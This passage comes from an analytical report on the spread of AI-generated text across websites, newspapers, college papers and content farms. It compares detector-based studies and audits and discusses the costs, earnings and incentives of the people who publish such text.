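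Page age explains part of the gap between .com and .edu, since universities keep so many old pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of .com pages and 20% of .edu pages date from after ChatGPT's release, and that AI wrote or helped write 49% of the new .com pages and 30% of the new .edu ones. The overall shares would be 29% and 6%, close to the real ones, even though the gap among new pages is much smaller. For age to explain the whole gap, the fraction of pages that are new would have to be nearly five times as large on .com as on .edu. That difference seems too large, but the published figures by domain type cover pages of all ages, so they can't rule it out.

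### Classifying whole sites

He and Govindan classified whole sites, which are a better unit than pages for studying actors because a few huge sites can outweigh thousands of small ones in a count of pages. Their system takes 15 pages of English prose from a site, removes text that repeats from page to page, and scores each page with Binoculars. A simple classifier then uses the nine values that divide those scores into tenths to decide whether AI text dominates the site.

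The classifier was trained and tested on 10,000 sites archived in 2014, which people must have written, and on 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the body of every page. With one page per site, it missed 15.2% of the AI sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human ones. It flagged at most three of 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished, so it detects replacement of human writing and largely ignores editing.

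The method works only on sites with enough prose. Of nearly 1.3 million sites drawn from Common Crawl, about 117,000 had 15 usable pages, and this requirement excludes many of the smallest businesses. AI text dominated 7.3% of the remaining sites. The share was 20.9% among the 2,839 sites whose pages first appeared in the archive in the first half of 2026.

What the AI-dominated sites do for a living is the more useful result here. He and Govindan had a language model sort sites by purpose, using sites from Common Crawl and from Bing search results. These are their counts as percentages:

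| Type of site | AI-dominated | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Services, such as plumbers and clinics | 36% | 29% |
| Editorial | 29% | 23% |
| Online shops | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate and search-optimised | 10% | 6% |
| Online software | 3% | 3% |
| Personal and organisational | 2% | 20% |
| Other | 6% | 8% |

The study classed a site as having a clear financial incentive if it sold something, carried advertisements or earned commission on links. In the Common Crawl sample, that was true of 79.6% of AI-dominated sites and 59.9% of the others. Most of the difference arises because personal and organisational sites are less common among AI-dominated sites, as the table shows. With those sites left out, service businesses make up 36% of both groups, editorial sites make up 30% of AI-dominated sites and 29% of the others, and affiliate sites make up 10% and 8%. Content farms were not much more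 likely than service businesses to be AI-dominated, at least among sites with enough pages to classify.

AI-dominated sites also make money differently from other sites. Subscription or donation links appeared on 3.1% of AI-dominated sites and 8.6% of others, and tools for building a mailing list appeared on 2.3% and 7.1%. Both gaps held within every type of site. AI-dominated sites more often used AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising service, and less often used ad networks that accept only high-quality publishers. Most of them seem to rely on visitors who come only once, usually from a search.

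Many AI-dominated sites have the same owner. Of these sites, 17.3% shared an AdSense account, compared with 8.8% of the others. The largest cluster was 18 sites on recipes, homes and lifestyle that shared one account. Each site credited its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the 18 sites held more than 290,000 posts, the equivalent of 14,500 sites with 20 pages each.

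### Why the estimates run from 10% to 50%

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages newly added to the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. The study kept the longest paragraph of each page if it had at least 100 words, then ran it through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of the newly added pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

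The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which estimates that AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of sampled articles from the first quarter of 2026. Graphite is a marketing firm that helps clients get more search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI articles and search, but its method is fairly careful. It ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results.

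| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | 21% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, any age, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, any age, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
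| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The estimates differ mostly because some cover all existing pages and others only new ones. Bestvater and colleagues' figures of 10% for all pages and 35% for new ones would be consistent if their dated pages were typical and about a quarter of all English pages dated from after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Bestvater and colleagues warn that these are not a random subset. Blog posts and news stories have dates more often than contact pages do. Graphite's sample is narrower still, with only articles and listicles, which are probably the easiest pages to produce with a chatbot.

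The gap between 10% and 33% is the hardest to explain, because both figures describe the stock of English pages and come from the same archive and detector, a month apart. Rough arithmetic accounts for a good part of it. Open Pangram's false-alarm rate in the smaller study was about 1%. If it caught 72% of AI text, that study's 10% would be corrected to (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. The smaller study also kept pages with almost no text, which the larger one excluded. If the 42% of pages that failed the larger study's length test contained no AI text, the share among the rest would be 13% / 0.58, or about 22%. The 33% covers only pages without a second language, and including bilingual pages lowers it to about 28%.

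The remaining gap is between 22% and 28%. In their own attempt to reconcile the figures, Visokay and colleagues calculated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if the menus were left in. The 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The two teams also set the detector's cut-off differently, which may explain the rest of the gap.

None of these figures is the definitive AI share of the web. The flow figures are the better guide to adoption order because they reflect what site owners are doing now, but the studies that break down their results by type of web address report stock figures.

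### Plateau or failing detector

Graphite's series rises from almost nothing to 35.9% in the year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then stays close to 50% from early 2025. The series from He and Govindan falls from 25.0% of sites first archived in early 2025 to 20.9% a year later. If adoption has really stopped growing, perhaps everyone inclined to use AI text already does.

The fall is probably not real, because newer models often evade Binoculars. In April 2025 He and Govindan built 45 sites with the AI tool of Wix, a commercial website builder, and their system caught nearly all of them. Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, and the system then caught none of 67 new sites. The typical page's Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, well inside the human range. If the true share of AI-dominated sites rose from 25% to 35% in a year while the fraction the detector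 could catch dropped from 100% to 60%, the measured share would fall from 25% to 21%, almost exactly as it does in the data. He and Govindan also suspect that newer models explain the fall, and they call their figures lower bounds.

Graphite's plateau is harder to dismiss because its three detectors missed between 0.07% and 1.97% of test articles on average, and the test included models from 2026. The test was easy, though. Graphite had each model write an article from a 100-word summary and didn't edit the result, whereas a careful publisher might rewrite the draft. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* similarly points out that many articles no longer have a purely human or purely machine author.

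The plateau can also be mostly reconciled with the largest sample, in which growth sped up from 4.6 points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 afterwards. The plateau is in the share of new pages that contain AI text, while the sample measures the share of all pages. If half of new pages contain AI text, the share of all pages that do keeps rising as new ones accumulate. Linear interpolation between Graphite's figures gives an average of about 35% of new articles between February 2023 and January 2025, compared with 50% since. With a steady supply of new pages, growth in the share of all pages should have risen by the ratio of the two, from 4.6 points a year to about 6.6.

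The remaining 1.5 points could come from pages other than articles, such as a plumber's list of services, whose owners may have turned to AI later, or from sites rewriting their old pages. Or Open Pangram may be mislabelling more human writing as AI than it did in 2021, for instance because people have started to write more like chatbots. So AI articles may well have levelled off, but there is little reason to think that AI text in general has.

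### AI text in search results

Graphite attributes the plateau it found to publishers learning that AI articles do badly in search. It had reported in May 2024 that AI wrote only 12% of the articles in Google's results and that human-written articles tended to rank higher.

He and Govindan came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Bing. Between February and August 2025, they searched it for 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow, a site of user-written instructions. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the first ten results was from an AI-dominated site. Those sites ranked only slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 against 11.

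Yet the underlying numbers are close. AI-dominated sites made up 13.6% of the classified sites in Bing's results, and AI articles made up 12% of the articles in Google's. They seem to conflict because they are compared with different things. Google's apparent penalty could come from comparing that 12% with AI's share of new articles, which was well over a third by 2024. Search results also contain years of older articles, so the AI share would be lower there even if Google ignored authorship. Bing's apparent lack of a penalty is just as uncertain, because the comparison covers only sites that had already reached the first 20 results and misses any that Bing had ranked lower.

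Either way, AI sites do get some search traffic, and a farm that depends on one-off visitors needs little else.

### Reputation, money or age

Both explanations from the cost model predict the broad order of adoption, with commercial and obscure sites first and institutions and prominent sites last. However, PageRank and domain type are only rough proxies for reputation. A well-linked site usually has a reputation to protect, but it also tends to have staff writers, decades of old pages and someone who must approve new ones. A .gov site has legal duties too. Any of these could keep the AI share low even if the owner gives no thought to scandal.

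In the most-linked tier, 11.6% of pages have AI text and 59.6% are on .com. Even if every AI page in that tier were on .com, AI text would be on at most 19.5% of its .com pages (11.6 / 59.6), well below the 29.5% for .com as a whole. So a commercial address is not enough to produce heavy AI use, and prominent companies use AI less than obscure ones. Reputation would explain that difference, but so would age, since some of the most-linked domains belong to long-established platforms such as Yahoo.

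The mailing lists are better evidence. Sites with subscribers have readers who could leave, unlike sites that rely on passing searchers. If reputational exposure discourages AI use, AI-dominated sites should have fewer subscription links than other sites of the same type, and they did for every type. Age is again a confounder, because the AI-dominated sites are mostly newer and have had less time to build a following. Causation could also run the other way, if readers decline to subscribe to machine-written pages.

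A site's age can't be the full explanation, because old sites have changed too. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after. On 4,774 of them (14.0%), the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only 334 sites met the same standard on average. One benefits-advice site kept the same author's name and subject throughout, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

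Sites that switched to AI also grew. Among old sites in Bing's results with regular activity before ChatGPT, the median AI-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT as before, compared with 0.7 times for the others. The cost model predicts this extra output when a page becomes cheap enough to earn back its cost, but owners who already wanted to expand may also be the most likely to use a chatbot.

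Reused domains also make links a less reliable measure of a site's reputation. Of the 1,669 AI-dominated sites in Bing's results that had archived pages from before 2023, a third had been nearly empty or had been inactive for years. CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Whoever runs such a site has the previous owner's links and reputation, and little to lose by damaging that reputation.

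A chatbot can help the owners of the tiny sites at the bottom of the PageRank order publish pages they might otherwise never write. The owner, perhaps a roofer or a dog walker, often does the writing in the evening and has no talent for it. Cost savings alone would not explain early adoption by these sites, because the typical one has between 9 and 28 pages in a snapshot, so automating them saves little in total.

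### How much of it is misuse

A high AI share at the edge of the web is therefore weak evidence of misuse. Most sites there belong to ordinary small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Affiliate and search-optimised sites, the category nearest to a content farm, made up one in ten of He and Govindan's AI-dominated sites, and some of the editorial sites belong in the same group. Content farms make up a larger share when pages are counted instead of sites, as the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites with 290,000 posts show, but neither count measures harm.

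The random samples do contain some deception. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites posing as blogs on subjects such as jewellery and science, with no advertisements. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings. The sites are meant to deceive search engines, and a visitor would see only a dull blog. The researchers recognised the scheme only because all 32 sites ran on the same code.

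Dolezal and colleagues looked for a more general harm, a rise in false statements. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each page and paid 50 people to check them against established sources. Months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false claims; the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant (−0.19, p = 0.27). With one data point a month, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and many small-business pages make few claims that an outsider could check. The result doesn't support the belief, held by three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed, that more AI text has meant more falsehood online.

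## Audits of newspapers and misinformation sites

Audits of news sites avoid two weaknesses of the web samples. They count only newly published articles, so old pages don't lower an outlet's AI share. They also compare outlets that sell a similar product, while the web samples mix sites that publish for different reasons, such as a roofer's and a university's. Because the audited outlets range from conspiracy sites to national dailies, the audits come closer to testing whether reputation keeps AI use low. But outlets with good reputations usually also have more money and staff, which makes the effect of reputation hard to isolate.

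### Misinformation and mainstream sites

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, collected 15.46 million English articles that 3,074 news sites published between January 2022 and May 2023. They classed 1,059 as misinformation sites because Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, lists them under "conspiracy/pseudoscience", or because earlier researchers had called them unreliable. The other 2,015 were mainstream sites, which the same sources place near the political centre or call reliable. These labels apply to whole sites, so an article on a misinformation site may be true. They also measure reliability, which differs somewhat from how much a site's reputation is at stake. Breitbart, for example, is listed as unreliable but has a large audience to lose.

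The researchers trained their own detector on articles from 19 language models. At the strict cut-off they chose, it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles from 2015 and caught 64% of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. It flagged 0.39% of articles on misinformation sites in January 2022 and 2.22% in May 2023. On mainstream sites, the share rose from 0.88% to 1.39% over the same period.

Hanley and Durumeric report these changes as increases of 474% and 57.3%, which exaggerates the contrast because the misinformation sites started near zero. The rise in percentage points is a better measure, since a constant false-alarm rate cancels out. It was about 1.8 points for misinformation sites and 0.5 for mainstream ones, or roughly 2.9 and 0.8 after allowing for AI articles that the detector missed. Even on misinformation sites, people probably wrote more than 95% of the articles in May 2023.

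Mainstream outlets were ahead at the start because some had automated their market reports for years. By 2019, Bloomberg was producing nearly a third of its articles with a system called Cyborg. The misinformation sites adopted later and led only in growth after ChatGPT. The detector may also flag formulaic English as AI-generated. It flagged about 16% of articles on two Chinese state-run sites, china.org.cn and the Global Times, ten months before ChatGPT's release.

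To isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Hanley and Durumeric used an interrupted time series, which compares each group of sites with its own past. They used a forecasting model, which predicts each value in a series from earlier values, to estimate how far the AI share jumped above its expected course on that date and whether it climbed faster afterwards. The jump was 0.50 percentage points across all misinformation sites. It was 0.04 points across all mainstream sites, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

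The next table splits the sites by popularity rank among all websites, using data from Google's Chrome browser. All figures are percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant jump.

| Popularity rank | Total rise, misinformation | Total rise, mainstream | Jump at release, misinformation | Jump at release, mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.10* | 0.03 |
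| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1.38 | 0.23 | 0.41* | 0.01 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1.55 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19* |
| Below 10 million | 3.42 | 2.13 | 1.68* | 0.79* |

Misinformation sites gained more than mainstream sites of similar popularity in every row, as reputational exposure would predict. But the least popular mainstream sites gained three times as much as the most popular misinformation sites, so popularity mattered more than whether a site was classed as misinformation. An obscure site has little money and few readers to lose, and either could explain a larger gain. Lack of money alone does not explain the table well, because the mainstream sites' gains shrank from 0.36 to 0.14 points as popularity fell, then rose sharply in the last row. A site ranked five-millionth surely has a smaller budget than CNN, yet sites of that size gained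 less than sites of CNN's size.

The AI share of articles on the most popular mainstream sites did not jump at the release, though it began to climb slightly faster afterward. These sites had the most to lose. The technology site CNET, for example, published AI articles that turned out to be full of errors.

Hanley and Durumeric say their analysis is not causal, and there are other reasons for caution. A few misinformation sites drove the rise in early 2023 and cut back sharply a month later, so the group's average depends on a handful of owners. Some sites may also be labeled unreliable because their owners publish carelessly, and careless owners would try a chatbot early whether or not they feared exposure. The lists also leave out sites that opened after ChatGPT's release, including most AI content farms.

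The researchers also searched for phrases that ChatGPT produces when it refuses a request, such as "as an AI language model". They found 570 articles with such phrases on 280 sites, and the number rose after ChatGPT's release. This is limited evidence of machine-written articles, because journalists who write about ChatGPT quote the same phrases. Forbes and the Daily Mail had the most, and The Register, a technology news site, was also near the top.

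### Small newspapers and large ones

Two years later the shares were several times higher, at least at newspapers. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers posted online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others AI-generated, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers.

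This gap is less solid than it appears, because each figure pools all the articles in its group and so gives more weight to newspapers that publish more. When Russell and colleagues weighted every newspaper equally, the average AI share was 8.5% at the 750 smaller papers and 5.0% at the 24 large ones. The medians were closer, at 2.9% and 1.8%, and the difference was not significant in a rank-based test. A randomly chosen small paper would have a higher AI share than a randomly chosen large one only about half the time.

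Most small newspapers use little or no AI, and a minority use a great deal. The AI share at individual small papers ranged from 0% to 100%. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 bylines in the sample, about 4%, had any AI text under them. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019, count only printed copies, and are available for half of the papers.

Some of the AI text in small papers may come from press releases, which short-staffed papers reprint. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026. That was about double the share a year earlier, so it was probably around a quarter when Russell and colleagues began collecting data. At that rate, a small paper that filled a quarter of its site with press releases would show about 6% AI text even if its staff never used AI. Reprinted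 Associated Press stories have the opposite effect, making a small paper look more human-written than its own reporting is.

Machine translation of human-written articles probably doesn't explain the high AI share in Spanish and other non-English articles. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's AI scores fell on average.

According to FE News, four of the paper's authors work for Pangram, including its co-founder Max Spero. Pangram sells an AI detector, so a study that finds widespread hidden AI text is good publicity for the company. The evidence for the detector's accuracy is fairly strong, though. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

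Russell and colleagues also ran another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It flagged 392 of the 500 that Pangram had flagged and passed 490 of the 500 that Pangram had passed as human. If these rates held everywhere, GPTZero would flag about 9.0% of articles overall, almost the same share as Pangram. But it would flag 3.3% of articles at large papers and 9.1% at small ones, a ratio of under three to one, compared with more than five to one for Pangram. The low figure for large papers is the most sensitive to the choice of detector.

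AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025) records that in June 2026 the team added articles up to 12 June 2026, switched to version 3.3 of the Pangram detector and re-scored the older articles. It gives no new overall rate, so 9.1% in summer 2025 remains the latest published one. Any later rate would be comparable only with the re-scored 2025 figures, because a new version of the detector can change the measured rate even if the newspapers haven't changed.

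### What owners decide

Many American newspapers belong to chains, and papers in the same chain often share a policy on AI. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which mostly own small-town papers, both had AI text in more than 15% of their articles. The share was under 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, the Jeff Bezos company that owns the Washington Post.

Hearst publishes small local dailies as well as the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle, so a small paper does not have to be a heavy user of AI. But Hearst can also support its local papers with income from television and business data, so this does not separate the effect of reputation from that of budget. Comparing the large and small papers of a single owner would be a better test, but Russell and colleagues break down each owner's articles by topic instead.

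AI use on those topics is still evidence of how chains decide whether to adopt it. Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com and al.com, used AI in 81% of its weather stories. It is one of the heaviest adopters, even though its sites are prominent in their regions. One weather system can serve every paper in the chain, which spreads the fixed cost. Advance also tells readers that it uses AI for weather, so exposure can't hurt its papers, though errors still can.

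Boone's use was much broader. Pangram flagged 67.7% of its science and technology articles and 55.7% of its lifestyle articles. Across all newspapers, the topics with the highest average AI scores after weather were science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%), while crime and religion were both just above 5%. The score for health is surprising if fear of mistakes discourages AI use, because a wrong sentence about medicine can do real harm. One possible reason is that an invented fact about vitamins seldom draws a complaint, while a false accusation in a crime report can lead to a lawsuit. Another is that many health stories start as press releases.

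### Guests and staff at the same newspaper

A comparison within a single paper holds its name, readers and finances constant. Russell and colleagues made one at three national papers, using 3,420 opinion pieces and 10,129 articles from the summer of 2025. These are the percentages with AI text:

| | Opinion | News |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Wall Street Journal | 5.0% | 0.7% |
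| New York Times | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| All three | 4.6% | 0.7% |

The gap between opinion and news articles is large at two papers and modest at the third, and it comes mostly from guest writers. Veteran opinion columnists had AI text in fewer than 0.5% of their pieces, about the same rate as the news desks. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI most, and many of them had AI text in every piece they published in the sample.

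The newspaper's budget is the same for staff and guest writers, so it cannot explain the difference. Its reputation cannot either, at least directly. Russell and colleagues point out that guests work outside a newsroom's editorial process. Guests also have different incentives because, in the cost model's terms, they keep the time saved while the newspaper bears much of the loss if readers find out. An editor at the Washington Post may care a great deal about the newspaper's reputation but doesn't see a senator's staff write a guest article.

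Reputational exposure probably depends on whether a writer's standing rests on having written the words, rather than on fame. Some guest writers were Nobel laureates and senators, with far more fame to lose than a staff reporter, so they would be the most careful writers in the paper if fame were the deciding factor. A columnist who publishes a chatbot's prose has failed at the job, but few readers expect a senator to draft an article alone. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known and needs a separate test.

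The comparison also does not control for the writers' costs. An executive's time is expensive, so a chatbot saves more money for an executive than for a columnist whose job is to write. Cost and reputational risk therefore predict the same order of adoption among individuals too.

Some staff writers also use AI freely. Russell and colleagues checked the earlier work of ten reporters who had each published several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT, then 15.7% of it in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. For the heaviest user, the 2025 share was 90.1%, or 519 of 576 articles. The researchers chose these reporters because of their flagged articles, so the figures don't show how common AI use is among reporters in general. Most of the ten had over a decade in journalism and took up AI despite their established habits.

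### College papers

*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI use at college, local and major news outlets. It covered about 16,800 opinion pieces published between 2020 and November 2024 by 25 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada. A piece counted as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged the whole text. After ChatGPT's release, the AI share grew 10.07-fold at local outlets and 8.63-fold at college newspapers, but only weakly at major outlets such as CNN and the Guardian.

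These multiples start from very small numbers. The sample has 2,271 college opinion pieces from 2020 to 2022 and 789 from 2023 and 2024. If the detectors had flagged two of the earlier pieces, an 8.63-fold rise in the rate would mean about six flagged later pieces. Some flags also have nothing to do with chatbots. In a second sample of 21,500 local media articles, Ansari and colleagues noticed that some flagged radio and broadcast items were templates, such as weather forecasts and subscription advertisements.

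Counting only fully AI-written articles also understates AI use at major outlets more than at other newspapers. In Russell and colleagues' data, about 86% of the AI use at the three national papers was mixed human and AI text, compared with 43% across all newspapers. The share of news articles with any AI text was about 13 times higher across all newspapers than at the national three, and the share written entirely by AI was more than 50 times higher. Writers at prominent outlets do use AI, but they keep more of their own text.

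College editors act as if they have something to lose from AI use. In April 2024 The State Press, the student paper at Arizona State University, retracted several articles because of AI use and announced a zero-tolerance policy. The Michigan Daily's rules allow editors to fire a staff member who uses generative AI for content. The Harvard Crimson was more relaxed and ran an opinion piece that ChatGPT had written, with a note saying so.

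The editors' strictness has not kept AI out, because the students who write the articles have their own reasons to use it. They write between classes for little or no pay and leave within a few years. The usual argument that AI saves on wages hardly applies, because the paper pays almost nothing for articles, but a chatbot can save a student an evening's work. As with the guest writers, the person who decides to use the chatbot is not responsible for the paper's reputation.

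### Errors and disclosure

Accuracy is one reason for newspapers to be cautious about using AI text. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and in five of the human ones. In an article celebrating its own history, one newspaper said it printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week.

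This is a much clearer difference than Dolezal and colleagues found on the web as a whole, perhaps because news articles are full of names, dates and quotations that someone can check. Some of the difference may come from the newspapers rather than the software. If the AI articles came mainly from papers with few editors, those papers would probably have made more mistakes even without AI.

Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, that the detector Pangram had flagged for AI use. Only seven disclosed AI use to readers. Of the 200 papers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it, and two, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, banned it. For each of those two papers, either the detector was wrong or the ban had been broken.

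This silence makes the chance of discovery (q in the cost model) small, which should weaken reputational exposure as an explanation. Yet the large papers' newsrooms still use little AI. Their editors may overestimate the risk of discovery, or the possible loss may be so large that even a tiny chance matters. They may also refuse to print text that has a two-in-five chance of containing an error, in which case the quality bar would be the restraint. The audits don't show which explanation is right. The chance of discovery has probably risen since 2025, because AI News Audit's public dashboard lets readers and rivals look up a newspaper's flagged articles.

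## Content farms and partisan pages: counts and investigations

The audits of news sites left out most AI content farms, but NewsGuard's tracker counts them. Journalists and disinformation researchers have also investigated some of the operators, and their reports include a few real costs and earnings to compare with the cost model's invented ones.

### NewsGuard's count

In spring 2023, NewsGuard published its first count, of 49 sites in seven languages, some of which put out hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Soon afterwards the number more than doubled in two weeks, MediaPost reported. It was nearly 1,000 when The Decoder covered it, and *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gave 1,121 for 11 November 2024. In March 2026 the total was 3,006 sites in 16 languages.

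| Date | Sites found | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 49 | |
| November 2024 | 1,121 | about 60 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | about 120 |

NewsGuard reported in March 2026 that its list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. No later total seems to be public. If that pace continued, the list would hold between 5,600 and 7,400 sites by early December 2026.

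The jump in the first weeks probably came partly from NewsGuard's analysts finding sites that already existed, since it is unlikely that as many AI news sites opened in a fortnight as in all the months before. The recent figures also partly reflect detection, because NewsGuard has changed how it searches. Its analysts used to look for signs such as a chatbot's error message left in an article. Now Pangram's detector flags news sites with a substantial portion of AI text, and the analysts check them and remove false alarms.

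The pace of 300 to 500 sites a month must be recent, because NewsGuard added 1,885 sites in the 16 months after November 2024, enough for only about six months at the lower rate. People may have begun opening many more sites in late 2025, but better detection could also explain the faster growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 AI content farms open every month and analysts searching by hand find 60 of them. If a detector then lets the analysts find 400 a month, including older sites they had missed, the list grows almost seven times as fast even though farms are opening at the same rate. Anyone could separate the two causes if NewsGuard published the date when each site first carried AI text.

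The definition may have loosened too. The press release announcing the new system omits one of the tracker's four criteria, a lack of human oversight, which Sadeghi and colleagues still listed five days later. A detector can't establish whether an editor read and approved an AI draft, because approval leaves no trace in the text. If NewsGuard's analysts no longer check for human oversight, some recently added sites would not have qualified in 2023.

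### The missing denominator

NewsGuard's tracker counts content farms that use AI, but not all the content farms that could have adopted it. Without that total, a count can rank groups of adopters in the wrong order. Suppose that in June 2023, 200 of 20,000 content farms and 30 of 1,500 newspapers were using a chatbot. A list of the farms would be nearly seven times as long as a list of the newspapers, even though a larger share of newspapers had adopted AI (2% versus 1%). The tracker also can't be used to compare the two groups, because it excludes outlets that disclose their use of AI or supervise it properly.

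O'Connor gives a different ratio, of fake outlets to real ones, writing that a website claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake. A pink slime site can be fake without using a language model, though.

The number of sites found also depends heavily on who is counting. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) profiles the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who in early 2024 began to get Google alerts from news sites he had never heard of and discovered that their reporters did not exist. He has since identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Many of them translate or paraphrase articles by real journalists to win traffic from Google.

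Fewer than 300 operators run most of Manach's sites, so each has at least 25 on average. Operators decide whether to adopt generative AI, so a count of sites counts the same decision many times. These few hundred French operators may be a small or a large fraction of the people who were running content farms in France in 2022. Similarly, a single pro-Russian campaign, Storm-1516, accounts for about one in eight sites on NewsGuard's list.

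### What an article costs

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that the operators of a network called AutoBait spent less than $2.25 on each article page. The figure comes from DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online advertisements appear and sells a tool for avoiding AI sites. *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, by DoubleVerify researchers Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), describes more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but shared the same AI-generated slideshows. The operators had left their prompts and settings in the sites' JavaScript, which every visitor's browser downloads.

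From this code the researchers calculated a cost of four cents a slide. The longest articles had 56 slides and would have cost $2.24 each, while an article of ten slides would have cost 40 cents. Nagornov and colleagues wrote that a page "may cost less than $2.25", a figure based on the longest articles, but Axios reported it as actual spending.

Nearly all of the estimated cost is for images, which are four cents each from the image generator FLUX 1.1 pro. The prompt asked for 50 to 70 words with each image, so the longest articles had about 3,400 words, or roughly 4,500 tokens. At the token prices given earlier, that text would cost between a fifth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna and 22 cents with GPT-6 Astra. The estimate leaves out hosting, web addresses, the operators' time and any visitors they paid for. Paying for visitors could easily be the largest cost, since unknown slideshow sites have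 few regular readers.

Each slide had room for eight banner ads, so a reader who clicked through all 56 slides would see at least 448. At a modest hypothetical rate of $1 per thousand ads shown, that reader would bring in 45 cents, and five such readers would cover the cost of the article. A reader who left after ten slides would bring in eight cents, so the operators would need 28 of them to cover the cost. They seem to have planned for short visits, because the prompt told the model to put the most shocking points in the first five to ten slides.

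Nobody seems to have reviewed much of this text. Nagornov and colleagues found that it was often nonsensical on a close reading, but this hardly affects a site's income, because the site earns its money before the reader notices. The quality bar was so low that nearly every draft was usable, which removes the review cost from the cost model. Musser doubted that many propagandists would leave a 2023 model unsupervised, but by 2026 at least one advertising business had left a model unsupervised.

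Gilit Saporta, a director at DoubleVerify, told Axios that fraudsters are "always going to be early adopters" of a useful new trick. AutoBait is poor evidence for this claim, though it may well be true. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) had already described another network of over 200 mostly AI-generated properties, and neither investigation reports when the operators started using AI or compares them with honest publishers.

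### What the pages earn

Operators seldom disclose their income, but a man in Pakistan told reporters that a single Facebook page earned him about $1,500 a month. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), he used Britain Today, a page with 192,000 followers, to call for the deportation of all Muslims from the United Kingdom. He is a devout Muslim, and his other accounts shared verses from the Quran. He earned the money through a Facebook programme that pays creators a share of advertising income and bonuses for popular posts.

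His method required little skill. He had paid other creators to teach him and watched YouTube tutorials. In one tutorial he sent to the reporters, the presenter asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes the summary into the video editor CapCut, which turns it into a video, and has ChatGPT make the thumbnail. He also copied real footage from other platforms and added captions. He claimed not to understand the posts because his English was poor, but the reporters doubted this because so much of the message was visual.

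The cost model assumes an actor who already pays writers and can replace some of them, but the operator of Britain Today had none. Generative tools let him enter the business by supplying the English and design skills he would otherwise have needed. An adoption order that starts from organisations that existed in 2022 leaves out actors like him, who became publishers and AI users at the same time.

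The Bureau had earlier investigated a larger operation in Sri Lanka with ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined audience of 1.6 million. Almost all of these pages and groups posted against migrants in the United Kingdom. The ten most-viewed posts had 45 million views in total. One AI-generated picture of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, with a caption asking whether the military should secure the borders, received 123,000 likes.

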